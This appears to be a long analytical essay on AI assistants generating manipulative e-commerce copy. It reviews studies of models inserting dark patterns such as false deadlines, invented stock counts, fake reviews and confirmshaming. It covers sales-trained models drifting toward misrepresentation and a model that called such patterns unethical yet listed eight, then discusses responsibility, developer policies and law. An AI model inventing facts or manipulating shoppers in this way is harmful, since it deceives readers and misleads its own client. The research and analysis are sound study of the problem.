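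Another 114 instances involved missing information, often a sign-up form that asked for an email address without a privacy policy. That could be a serious omission on a finished website, but it is harder to judge in a single component because the policy might appear elsewhere on the page.

### Wording alone

Social engineering is the category closest to deceptive or pressuring copy. It includes claims about urgency and popularity, as well as appeals to guilt and loss. Chen and colleagues recorded 149 instances, so at most 13.8% of the 1,080 components had one. This is a better guide than 55.8% to how often the models wrote pressure into the copy, although it leaves out some misleading text from other categories, such as 24 instances of high product ratings shown without the number of voters.

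Some of the 149 may also be acceptable, such as the cancellation screens that only listed the benefits a member would lose. Others warned that a current promotional price might not be available to anyone who left and came back, which the model had no basis for saying because it had no information about the shop's prices. The worst screens, which the annotators classed as forced action, offered only "Pause Membership" to people who wanted to cancel.

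The deal banners show why the types matter. A banner could count as having a dark pattern because of its colours, so the 100% rate does not mean that every banner contained a lie. Social engineering was common in banners, though, so many probably also had questionable copy.

Krauß and colleagues found much more of this wording, with 11 limited-time messages on 20 pages. Their participants asked for whole pages and then twice asked for better results, while Chen and colleagues asked for one component at a time and did not follow up. Someone using an assistant for a real shop could do either, but asking again when sales are disappointing seems very natural.

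### Are people any better?

Chen and colleagues compared their results with the dark patterns that Mathur and colleagues found on human-made shopping sites. Social engineering made up 91.0% of the dark patterns on those sites but 14.0% of those from the models. Interface interference, which includes steering people with colour and layout, made up 5.6% on the human-made sites and 63.2% from the models. Chen and colleagues infer that human designers use visual tactics more sparingly.

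The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the crawl of the human-made sites collected only text and would have missed red buttons and oversized banners, however common they were. Excluding interface interference from both sets, social engineering makes up about 96% of the remaining dark patterns on human-made sites and 38% of those in the models' components. That gap is still large, but the components also gave the models little opportunity to write some kinds of copy. For instance, a message about what other shoppers are buying fits a full page better than a search panel.

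These figures are also shares of all dark patterns, so they don't show whether a model uses more of them than a person would. To find out, researchers could give copywriters and models the same brief and have people judge the copy without knowing who wrote it.

### What the instructions changed

The business goals in the system prompt were ordinary, such as maximizing revenue and reducing abandoned carts, and none mentioned deception. With these goals, 68.3% of components had a dark pattern, compared with 52.5% when the prompt favoured neither side.

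The business goals added 210 instances of dark patterns, most of them visual: 175 were interface interference, and 31 were social engineering, which relies on wording. The increase in social engineering was still large, at about three quarters, since the totals that Chen and colleagues report mean there must have been roughly 40 instances without the business goals.

Rules written for users had less effect. The rate fell 5.8 points to 46.7%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The rules covered usability, such as making functions visible and tasks efficient, and a bright sale banner can satisfy them.

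Chen and colleagues therefore tried three other system prompts in a second study, with two of the models and six types of component. One told the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative design. Another gave six rules for doing so. The third gave twelve rules based on human values, such as protecting people's economic interests and helping them feel calm and in control. The table compares these 216 new components with matching ones from the first study.

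| System prompt | Components with a dark pattern, out of 72 | Instances of social engineering |
|---|---|---|
| No added rules | 39 (54.2%) | 11 |
| Usability rules | 41 (56.9%) | 10 |
| "Avoid deceptive design" | 35 (48.6%) | 11 |
| Deceptive design defined | 33 (45.8%) | 12 |
| Human values | 28 (38.9%) | 11 |

The human-values prompt did best, but the differences among the five prompts were not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The improvement came entirely from Gemini, whose count fell from 22 to 11. DeepSeek-V3's count stayed at 17 with or without the human-values rules.

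In the last column, social engineering barely changed, even though one of the six rules in the definition told the models not to exploit cognitive biases. With only about a dozen instances per prompt, the study could have missed a modest improvement, and it didn't include cancellation screens. But it found no sign that these general instructions made the wording less manipulative. Some of the changes they did produce have little to do with honesty. One model cited informed consent as its reason for labelling a button "View Details" instead of "Buy Now", although "Buy Now" is an honest label.

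### Training on what sells

A sales goal can also enter through training. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Each model wrote competing sales pitches for electronic products from their Amazon descriptions. GPT-4o mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on the pitches and chose between them. El and Zou then trained each pitch-writing model on the winning pitches. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

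To measure deception, the researchers had GPT-4o compare each pitch with the product description and flag misrepresentation. They ran this check three times, averaged the results, and had people verify the check's accuracy. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After the second kind of training, the pitch advertised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although silicone did not appear in the product description.

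| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

El and Zou summarize the result as a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The 6.3% is the margin by which the trained Llama's pitches beat an even split in head-to-head contests, and misrepresentation rose 5.7% in that run. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand.

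The direction of the change is still worrying, because El and Zou report that it occurred even when they told the models to be truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. Few of those pitches were misleading, so this doesn't show that people preferred the misleading ones. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40% to 57%, but its pitches sold hardly any better. Training on customers' choices may make a model's claims more specific and vivid whether or not that helps sales.

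Few shops train their own models, but a shop could apply the same pressure by asking an assistant for ten banners and keeping the one with the highest conversion rate. If a banner with a false deadline sells best, the shop will keep it even if the other nine were honest.

### "Make that less manipulative"

Models can also remove dark patterns from existing pages. In *Don't Detect, Just Correct*, Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the code of 22 manipulative designs and four fair ones and asked it to "Make that less manipulative". They fed each result back for further changes and repeated the whole process five times.

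The results were best after three rounds, when GPT-4o had removed the manipulation completely in 45% of cases and partly in another 24%. In 16% it had caused a serious failure, such as deleting a necessary button or inventing a fact. Adding 12 rules to the prompt raised complete removal to 72% and lowered partial removal to 19% and serious failures to 3%.

Those later figures are probably optimistic. Schäfer and colleagues wrote the extra rules after seeing what went wrong on the same 26 designs, so the longer prompt might do less well on new ones. Only one person rated the redesigns from that prompt, whereas two people had discussed every redesign from the short prompt.

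With the short prompt, GPT-4o quickly removed the shaming text from refusal buttons but often turned the button grey, which replaced a verbal trick with a visual one. It sometimes reversed the meaning of a confusing tick-box label, so readers would do the opposite of what they intended. It also added unchecked claims that customers could cancel a subscription at any time, which are as risky as unchecked stock counts. The longer prompt didn't entirely stop these claims.

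With the longer prompt, GPT-4o always removed countdown timers within two rounds. That counts as a success on a test page, but on a real page the model could delete a true deadline, because it can't tell a true deadline from a false one by looking at the code.

Revising a page seems to have worked better than Chen and colleagues' preventive instructions, possibly because a dark pattern is easier to find in a finished page than to avoid while writing. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because Schäfer and colleagues built most of their pages around obvious dark patterns.

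### Asking for deception outright

None of these four studies measured how often a model refuses an explicit request for deceptive copy. After the main study by Krauß and colleagues, one of them made a related request, asking ChatGPT to invent new kinds of deceptive pattern. ChatGPT replied that such techniques are unethical and then supplied eight. One was a five-second countdown for accepting a free trial, designed to leave people no time to think.

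When a researcher asked about deceptive patterns by name in a single conversation, ChatGPT criticized them. In the main study, it rarely commented on them when it added them to a page itself. A client who asks for "more sign-ups" may therefore get less warning than one who asks for a deceptive pattern by name. However, one conversation can't establish a refusal rate, and a researcher's question about design differs from a shop's request for a banner.

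One excluded participant had told ChatGPT to "force users sign up to the newsletter". The researchers say the excluded conversations contain an even greater variety of dark patterns, but they don't analyse those conversations in detail or separate participants who used forceful language from those excluded for other reasons.

All the models in these studies date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. The percentages may be too high or too low for the assistants that shops use now.

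### Why it happens

Krauß and colleagues think models imitate their training data, which includes web pages from shops full of countdowns and low-stock messages. This would explain why deal banners had so many dark patterns and search panels so few. Chen and colleagues may have encouraged imitation by asking for components that closely resembled those on real shopping sites.

Models have learned from marketing advice as well as shop pages, and much of that advice recommends urgency and social proof to people who want more sales. This may explain why the same models produced more dark patterns when they had business goals, which copying shop pages doesn't explain. ChatGPT's mention of "psychological triggers" in the shoe-shop study sounds much like such advice.

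A model may also treat "increase sales" as permission to put the shop's interests ahead of the reader's. The shoe-shop pages fit this explanation, since dark patterns spread from six pages to all 20 after participants asked for better results. But no control group asked for two rounds of some other improvement, such as clearer text. Any revision adds material to a page, which creates more chances for a dark pattern. The evidence from Chen and colleagues is stronger because only the rules in the system prompt differed. Even so, more than half of their components had a dark pattern when the model was given no business goal.

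Models may also invent facts because the request leaves them out. A deal banner needs a deal, a price and perhaps a closing date. Chen and colleagues supplied none of these and told the models not to use placeholder text, so a model could hardly finish a banner without making something up. This explains false discounts, deadlines and reviews well, but not confirmshaming, which requires no facts about the shop.

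The most plausible explanation for false claims is that the model has a sales goal but the brief contains no reason to buy now, so the model makes one up. Researchers could test this by giving models the same shoe-shop brief with and without a sales goal, and with and without the real closing date, stock count and customer reviews. If missing facts are the main cause, false claims should become rare once the facts are in the brief, even when the client wants more sales. If models treat the goal as permission to make false claims, some will still write "Ends tonight!" for a sale that, according to the brief, runs until June.

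## Who is responsible for copy written on request

Suppose a shoe shop's sale runs until June. The owner tells an AI assistant this but still asks for a banner that reads "Ends tonight!" The assistant writes it, the shop publishes it, and a reader hurries to buy boots that would have cost the same next week. The owner is plainly responsible. The assistant's responsibility is less obvious, and there is a reasonable argument that it did nothing wrong.

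An AI assistant can't pay a fine or give a refund, so in practice any blame that the client doesn't bear falls on the developer, the company that trained the model and decided how it should respond. Saying that an assistant shouldn't write a piece of copy is therefore a claim about what developers should build.

### The argument from authorship

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Lying means sincerely asserting something one believes to be false.
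2. A writer who drafts copy for a client isn't sincerely asserting what the copy says.
3. So an assistant that writes "Ends tonight!" for the shop isn't lying, even when the brief says that the sale runs until June.

The second premise comes from how people already treat speechwriters and translators. Readers take the banner as the shop's claim because it is on the shop's website. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, draws the same distinction between sincere assertions and performative ones, which both sides know don't directly express the speaker's own views. Writing a persuasive essay at a user's request is performative, so it isn't lying.

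The argument seems right for the banner, but it is weaker for details the client never asked for. If an assistant invents "Rated 4.8 by our customers" and adds it to a draft, a busy owner may assume the figure has a source. In that case, the assistant may have misled its own client.

Even for the banner, the argument proves little. Someone who prints counterfeit concert tickets for a tout tells nobody anything false, but the work is still objectionable because fans lose their money when the venue turns them away. Anthropic reasons the same way about Claude, whose honesty principles cover only its own assertions. Whether Claude should help somebody deceive others depends on its principles about avoiding harm. The objection to "Ends tonight!" therefore has to rest on how the banner affects the reader.

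Harm comes in degrees, and a developer can weigh it against the benefits of helping. A false deadline may keep a shopper from comparing prices, while a club member who can't find the cancel button loses €4.99 every month. Anthropic gives more weight to harm that Claude causes directly than to harm that other people freely commit with Claude's help. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody requested, and compares this to how a financial adviser is more culpable for moving a client's money into bad investments unasked than for doing so on the client's instructions.

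On that view, the dark patterns that models add when a client asks only for more sales are worse than the ones a client requests by name, because the first client may have wanted an honest page.

Most participants in the ChatGPT shoe-shop study thought that whoever wrote the prompts should be responsible for the result. They may be right, but others may be responsible too. For example, a printer is to blame for printing fake tickets even though the tout is fully to blame for selling them.

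### "The client would write it anyway"

A shopkeeper can type "Ends tonight!" in five seconds. If the assistant refuses, the same readers will see the same banner, so the refusal seems to protect nobody. This is reasonable to consider, and Anthropic includes the counterfactual impact of Claude's actions among the factors that affect how much a potential harm should count.

A model gives much the same answer to everyone who sends much the same request, so its answer to one shopkeeper works as a policy. Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message, then asking which response would be best across all of them.

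Suppose 1,000 shops ask for an "Ends tonight!" banner without mentioning a closing date, and the sale ends that night at only 700 of them. An assistant that writes the line without asking produces 300 false banners. If it asks for the date first, perhaps 200 of the 300 owners whose sales continue will correct the line or drop it, and the other 100 will lie to the assistant or write the banner themselves. The defence holds only for those 100, because the other 200 had no firm plan to deceive anybody. Asking also means that the 700 honest owners have to answer one extra question.

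Nobody knows what share of owners with a false deadline would publish it regardless. If nearly all of them would, asking about the deadline would be a nuisance with no benefit. But the evidence on how people use these assistants suggests otherwise. Participants in the shoe-shop study never asked for false claims and were mostly happy with whatever ChatGPT supplied.

Thinking in policies can also be a reason to write the copy. Anthropic accepts that some tasks would be fine even if most people requesting them had bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. A sale banner can do little harm to any one reader, so a few dishonest shops are no reason to refuse to write banners for all shops.

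Developers can also use this defence, arguing that a competitor's assistant will write the line if theirs won't. A determined client will find another supplier, but few clients will change assistants over one line of a banner.

Some philosophers would reject the defence even where it is factually correct. Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who is offered a job developing weapons he opposes and knows that a keener chemist will take it if he declines. Williams thought an ethics concerned only with outcomes misses something, because it matters to George that he would be the one making the weapons. Anthropic appeals to a similar idea when it says that handing over instructions for making dangerous gases without hesitation wouldn't be in line with Claude's character, even if a user could find them elsewhere. The reply about policies is better for sales copy because it doesn't depend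 on whether software has any integrity to protect, which is debatable.

### "The law should set the limit"

One defence of writing any lawful copy on request is that legislatures and courts have already decided what shops may tell their customers. On this view, an assistant should leave the rest to regulators, who answer to the public in a way that a software company doesn't.

The defence does little to help the client with false deadlines, invented stock counts and hidden compulsory charges, because the law already prohibits them in most cases. The dispute is about copy that pressures users without deceiving them, especially confirmshaming.

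The law varies by country, so a shop in Ohio that ships to Ireland has readers under two sets of rules, and its brief may mention neither country. The law is also slow, as the Emma Sleep case showed, and the Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. An assistant that declines only what the law already prohibits will keep writing some copy that legislators consider unfair.

Defenders of writing such copy on request have a good argument that a private company shouldn't ban a button the law allows. If a freelance copywriter turns down a job because they find "Hurry, hurry, hurry!" vulgar, the shop will hire someone else. But when a handful of developers supply most of the assistants, their distaste could keep a lawful style of advertising from thousands of shops, which would have no vote and no appeal. Because a model's answer is effectively a policy at that scale, developers have reason to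 be modest about their own taste.

This answer works against objections of taste, since exclamation marks, puns and gushing praise for a boot are the client's choice. It is less convincing for a button that works only by making readers uncomfortable about refusing, because the objection is to how the shop treats them. But the harm is slight and the law unsettled, so a developer that lets its assistant supply the button, perhaps with a plain alternative beside it, hasn't done anything terrible. A developer that lets its assistant write a false deadline because the client's country rarely prosecutes has a much weaker excuse.

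### "Only the client knows the facts"

The assistant can't check a shop's stock or sale dates. If the owner falsely says that a sale ends on Sunday, the owner has deceived the assistant as well as the readers. Anthropic holds that when someone gives false context to get help, at least part of the responsibility for any harm shifts to that person, and that Claude behaves reasonably if it acts on a sensible reading of what it has been told. An assistant that demanded proof of every closing date would be of little use to honest shops, which are probably the majority.

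But the defence works only when the client has supplied a fact. It doesn't cover "Only 3 left" when the brief never mentioned stock, because an assistant that lacks a number has a reason to ask for it or leave it out. It also doesn't cover "Ends tonight!" when the owner has said that the sale runs until June, because the brief shows that the claim is false. The defence is irrelevant to confirmshaming, because no fact about the shop would make it fair to insult customers for declining an offer.

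### What the developers have published

Developers publish two kinds of rules relevant to who is responsible for copy written on request. Usage policies set out what clients may do with a model, and documents like Anthropic's constitution describe how the model should behave.

In the constitution, Anthropic distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from third parties, whose interests Claude should still take into account. The first group includes operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users, the people who talk to it. A shop that asks Claude for a banner is therefore an operator or a user, while its shoppers are third parties.

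Oddly, this distinction makes Claude's rules on false urgency depend on whether the shopper is talking to Claude. Anthropic says that Claude should by default never manipulate *users* against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency. It also tells Claude not to facilitate clearly illegal actions against users, including breaches of consumer protection law. These rules directly protect shoppers if the shoe shop runs a Claude chatbot and instructs it to tell them that the sale ends tonight, because those shoppers are users. But if the shop asks Claude to put the same sentence on a banner, the rules don't mention the shoppers who read it, who aren't part of the conversation.

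In its general guidance for Claude, Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to produce deceptive or harmful artifacts, including written text, or to help people who are seeking to do so. A false deadline fits that description well enough. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. Harder cases depend on factors such as how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Anthropic also warns against moralizing, assuming bad intent and refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms. A developer could cite those factors to justify either writing or refusing to write a button label that shames users.

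The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 prohibits generating fake reviews. It also prohibits systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions.

OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is the Model Spec, its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that it means understanding what OpenAI, developers and users want and value, rather than obeying them to the letter.

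The reader of a banner is in none of those three groups. CNA describes the value called human agency as helping *users* make their own decisions, so readers must depend mostly on harm minimization. None of the changes the two outlets report is about advertising copy.

An older commitment could apply, though OpenAI probably wrote it with graver harms in mind than a newsletter pop-up. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) said it would not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", and the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that these red lines haven't changed. A shaming pop-up that 50,000 people see is manipulation at some scale. But the quoted sentence belongs to a principle about keeping humanity in control of AI, and it goes on to list undermining human autonomy and eroding participation in civic processes.

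The Model Spec's rules on law are more useful. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarizes the February 2025 version as requiring the model to comply with applicable laws, which included not producing illegal content. The only rule on manipulation in that summary concerned political views. thezvi adds that the latest revision puts more emphasis on violations of applicable law in explaining the purpose of the highest level of rules. A false deadline seems to fall under such a rule, although the offence is usually committed when the shop publishes the words, not when they are drafted.

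OpenAI's usage policies, as of October 2025, also forbid clients from using its services to manipulate or deceive people. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (December 2024 version) bars frauds, scams and other deceptive actions. Both cover a false deadline more clearly than a decline button worded to make the user feel guilty. Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, so the scope of OpenAI's ban on it is open to dispute.

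Models may also fall short of their developers' published rules. According to CNA, OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

### The Rytr case

In *Waltham Watch* (1963), a US federal appeals court held that those who give others the means to mislead the public themselves violate Section 5 of the FTC Act. Lawyers call this supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. In 2024 the FTC applied this doctrine to an AI writing assistant.

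Rytr sells subscriptions to a tool that drafts many kinds of text, and one option wrote testimonials and reviews. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC alleged that this option produced genuine-sounding reviews from minimal input, that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them, and that the option's "likely only use" was to help people deceive customers with fake reviews. The FTC announced the case in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of actions over deceptive uses of AI. Its complaint charged Rytr with supplying the means of deception and engaging in an unfair practice.

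JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* notes that Rytr hadn't posted any reviews itself. The company settled without admitting liability, and the final order of 16 December 2024 banned it from offering any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews or testimonials.

Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson wrote that the majority's theory would apply equally to makers of pencils, printers or word processors, since somebody might use them to write a false advertisement. He also objected to treating a tool as categorically illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. Both dissenters pointed out that the complaint didn't show that Rytr knew of any unlawful use.

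The dissent later became the FTC's official position. On 22 December 2025, the agency reopened the case and set the order aside in full. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) and Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order* both give this date. The reversal was the FTC's first action under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the agency to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. By then, according to Broadband Breakfast, the FTC's only members were Ferguson, now its chairman, and Mark Meador.

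The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* identifies three situations in which the agency or courts have recognized the doctrine and finds that the Rytr complaint matched none of them. The table adds a note on how each situation might apply to an assistant that writes sales copy.

| A supplier may be liable if | Why the FTC thought Rytr wasn't | An assistant that writes banners |
|---|---|---|
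| It gives sellers deceptive marketing material | The complaint didn't allege that Rytr itself created any | Could fit, if the developer counts as the creator of the words |
| Its product is inherently deceptive | The tool had honest uses, such as a first draft for a customer to edit | Doesn't fit, since most banners are honest |
| It knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to break the law | The complaint didn't allege that Rytr knew, or that anyone had published the reviews | Could fit, if the brief shows that the claim is false |

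The FTC's reasoning about the second row is persuasive. A general writing tool isn't inherently deceptive, and a company shouldn't be liable simply because a customer might misuse it.

The first row is more doubtful. The FTC treated the reviews as something Rytr's customers made with a tool, but the comparison with pencils is weakest here because a pencil doesn't add claims of its own. If a shopkeeper asks for a banner and the software supplies "Only 3 left!", the false claim came from the software. The FTC also counted quick, "genuine-sounding" reviews as evidence of a legitimate benefit to users, but a review that sounds genuine benefits other shoppers only if a real customer is behind it.

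A human copywriter whose brief said that a sale ran until June would know that "Ends tonight!" was false. If a business owner types the same brief into an AI assistant and no employee of the developer sees it, it is unsettled whether the developer knows too. "Reason to know" is a looser test than actual knowledge, and a developer that had read the research on invented stock messages might meet it.

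The case is poor evidence of how a court would rule. Rytr consented to the original order and then to its removal, so no judge examined either, and in December 2025 nobody was arguing for the order. A later Commission could also reverse the decision. The doctrine itself still stands, and the FTC said that it would still pursue people who use AI to break the law. The shoe shop is still liable for what it publishes, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

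### What the law expects of advertising agencies

Under settled American law, an advertising agency is liable for a client's deceptive advertisement if the agency took an active part in creating it and knew, or should have known, that it was deceptive. According to the FTC's guidance for small businesses, agencies can't simply rely on a client's assurance that it has evidence for its claims. In 2018 the agency Marketing Architects agreed to pay $2 million to settle charges by the FTC and the state of Maine over radio advertisements it had created for a client's weight-loss products.

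The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive can cover an agency as well as its client, because it defines a trader to include anyone acting in a trader's name or on its behalf. The UK advertising industry's code gives advertisers the main responsibility but requires agencies to follow it too.

An agency that uses an AI assistant keeps all these duties. If it sends the shoe shop a banner with a stock count that the assistant made up, it has taken an active part in creating the advertisement, and it should have known that the count was not real. Blaming the software would show that the agency had not checked the count.

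These rules also offer a model for assistants, because they require an agency to avoid falsehoods it has reason to notice, even though it isn't the speaker and often doesn't know the facts first-hand.

Part of the agency model doesn't transfer to AI assistants. An agency meets its client, charges enough to pay for research and can ask to see the sales records. An assistant gets a three-sentence brief, and its developer may serve millions of clients whose records it will never see. Making the developer check the evidence for every advertisement would probably end the service. A lighter, practical duty would require the assistant not to make up facts or write claims that the client's brief contradicts.

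### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

Ordinary sales copy will rarely meet all the conditions of the ban. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, in much the same sense as under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. But the AI Act also requires that the resulting decision cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, *significant* harm. A €6 handling charge or an unwanted newsletter isn't significant harm, though according to the recitals, harms can build up over time.

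It is also unclear whether the ban covers copy written for somebody else to publish. Article 5 describes a system that itself deploys manipulative techniques, which fits a chatbot that talks a lonely customer into a loan. When an assistant writes a banner, the shop decides whether to show it, so the reader never deals with an AI system. However, the Act prohibits using such a system as well as selling one, and the person harmed doesn't have to be the one using it. A regulator could argue that a shop is using the system to manipulate customers when it sends them deceptive messages generated with AI.

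Recital 29 weakens that argument for everyday advertising, because it doesn't treat common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law as harmful manipulation in themselves. The recital wouldn't protect a false deadline, which doesn't comply with the law. But an authority would find it far easier to bring a case under the Directive, where it wouldn't have to prove significant harm or address how the shop wrote the banner.

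The ban is more likely to matter for higher-stakes copy. Suppose an insurer used a model to write thousands of personal letters falsely warning recipients that they were about to lose their homes, and elderly people cancelled good policies to buy bad ones. The deception would be deliberate and would cause large losses. The insurer would be the obvious defendant, and the developer's position would depend on whether it had designed or sold the system for that kind of use.

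## Deciding on a request: write, ask, revise or decline

An assistant that never makes up facts or contradicts its client's brief will avoid the worst copy, but it still has to decide what to send back to a shopkeeper who wants a banner by noon. Three questions would settle most requests:

1. Does the copy state a fact, and does the client have it?
2. Will the reader learn the price and terms before committing?
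3. Is refusing or leaving as plain as accepting?

These questions are a proposal, and people who disagree about what an assistant owes to readers will answer them differently.

### Facts, terms and exits

The question about facts covers false urgency and fake scarcity. The assistant can accept a closing date or stock count that the client supplies, but shouldn't guess one if the brief doesn't give it. The assistant also has to consider what readers will infer, as well as what the words state. Otherwise, a sale that closes on Sunday and reopens on Monday would pass.

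Suppose a client asks for "Ends tonight!" and says nothing else about the sale. The assistant could accept this as the client's statement of when the sale ends, or it could ask, because people often type that line without thinking about the date. A reasonable compromise is to write the line and add, "This assumes the sale closes at midnight tonight." A client whose sale runs until June would then see the false assumption before publishing the banner. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) recommends something similar for unclear requests, which is to make a safe guess, state the assumptions and ask questions where appropriate.

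The question about price and terms covers drip pricing and trial offers. The proposed rule is that any price in the copy includes all compulsory charges, and that an introductory price appears beside the one that follows it. Details such as the notice period can wait until the sign-up page. A more permissive rule would let a banner leave out a compulsory charge wherever the law allows it, provided the payment page shows the total. A stricter rule would put every term in every advertisement, which would leave no room on a small banner for anything else.

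The question about refusing or leaving covers confirmshaming, double negatives and obstructive cancellation. The proposal allows one offer to pause when a member is leaving, if the button beside it is plainly labelled as cancelling the membership. Someone stricter might object to anything that encourages the member to stay, including that offer, while someone more permissive might accept any label on a button that works.

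Some copy that pressures the user still passes all three tests. An example is a pop-up with a clear price, a "No thanks" button and a discount code that really expires in fifteen minutes. The assistant can write that copy and suggest a longer deadline.

### Five ways to respond

The assistant should simply write most sales copy. Enthusiasm, puns and true deadlines need no comment.

If a fact is missing, the assistant can write the copy with a bracketed blank that the client must fill with real data, as in "The spring sale ends on [end date]." The client gets a nearly finished line and can see exactly what is missing.

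If the client's goal is fine but the requested wording is misleading, the assistant can write an honest version and briefly say what changed. If a sale runs until June, it could replace "Ends tonight!" with "The spring sale runs until 14 June" and add, "I've used the closing date from your brief." Requests like this contain a false premise. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update to the Model Spec clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

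Sometimes no honest wording can replace what the client asked for. A client might ask for a banner, a reminder email and five customer quotes, without supplying any quotes. The assistant should write the banner and the email, and say that the quotes have to come from customers. OpenAI similarly tells its models that when they can't fulfil an instruction, they should be explicit about the problem and then follow the remaining instructions.

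The assistant should decline the whole request only when deception or obstruction is the entire job. Even then, the client may have a legitimate goal that the assistant can help with. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model declines to help with the forgery and offers advice on dealing with the delay.

### Ten requests

The table applies the three questions to requests that the shoe shop, or a business like it, might send.

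| Request | What decides it | Response | Where others might differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The sale closes on Sunday at midnight. Make it urgent." | The client has the date | Write it: "Last weekend! The spring sale ends on Sunday at midnight." | Few people would object |
| "Add a low-stock line to the boots page." | Nobody has supplied a count | Write it with a slot: "[Number] pairs left in size [size]" | A permissive view allows "Selling fast" |
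| "Make up a stock count. Three sounds about right." | The client says the number is invented | Write an honest version with the same slot, and say that the number must come from stock records | A permissive view treats the number as the client's business |
| "Write the text for a ten-minute timer that restarts." | The deadline isn't real | Decline the timer text and deliver the rest of the page | A permissive view writes it, since the client runs the timer |
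| "Make the no button a guilt trip." | Refusing carries a small humiliation | Decline that label, supply "No thanks" and deliver the rest of the pop-up | A permissive view writes it where it is lawful |
| "Push our $1 trial." | The brief omits the later price | Write it with slots: "$1 for [trial length], then [price] a month until you cancel" | A permissive view leaves the later price to the sign-up page |
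| "Say trainers from €39. We add the €6 handling charge at payment." | Nobody can buy them for €39 | Write an honest version, "Trainers from €45", and say why the price changed | A permissive view accepts "€39 plus €6 handling" |
| "Tell members who are cancelling what they'll lose." | The losses are real and the cancel button is clear | Write it once, beside "Cancel membership" | A strict view leaves it out |
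| "Make cancelling confusing so fewer people leave." | Confusion is the purpose | Decline the whole request, and offer a clear page with one option to pause | A strict view leaves out the pause as well |
| "Write 12 dark patterns for staff training." | The readers know they are examples | Write them, with a note on what is wrong with each | A strict view asks about the training first |

The guilt-trip button is the hardest case to decide, because the harm is slight and the law is unsettled. But the assistant withholds very little by declining, since the client still gets a working pop-up and can type a different label in seconds. If the client asks again, the assistant can give the same short answer without arguing.

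A request for an invented stock count or a restarting countdown timer can be innocent. A designer may need a placeholder number for a mock-up, and the assistant can write "3 left (sample)". A timer can restart every midnight without misleading shoppers if new deals replace the old ones.

Training examples can contain the same words as a deceptive banner, but the staff who read them aren't deciding whether to buy anything. OpenAI draws a similar distinction about shoplifting. Its models should decline to explain how to get away with it, but should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for, even though a thief could pose as an owner. The case for helping is stronger with sales copy because anyone can find "Only 3 left!" on a shop's website. A note on what is wrong with each line helps the trainees and makes the examples slightly more work to misuse. If the client then asks the assistant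 to remove the notes, add the shop's own product names and fit each line to a banner, the request is no longer for training material.

An assistant needs to apply the three questions to every new draft, because ChatGPT added many of its dark patterns to the shoe-shop pages after people asked for better results. If a client asks for stronger copy and the shop offers free returns, moving that offer to the top may help more than adding a false deadline.

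### Asking or leaving a slot

When a fact is missing, the assistant can ask for it before writing anything, or write the copy and leave a slot for the fact. A comparison over 1,000 requests, in which all the rates are assumed, shows what each policy gains and loses.

Suppose 1,000 shops ask for a sale banner. In 600 cases the brief gives the closing date, and in 400 it doesn't. Of those 400 shops, 300 have a date in mind and 100 haven't set one. The other assumptions are:

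- 5% of clients give up when the assistant asks a question before writing.
- 5% of clients who receive a slot publish the banner with the brackets still in it.
- Of the remaining clients who have no closing date, one in five invents a date when asked, and two in five invent one to fill a slot, because filling a blank may feel less like lying.
- An assistant that guesses writes "Ends tonight!" on all 400 banners. None of those sales ends that night, and half the clients notice and correct the line.

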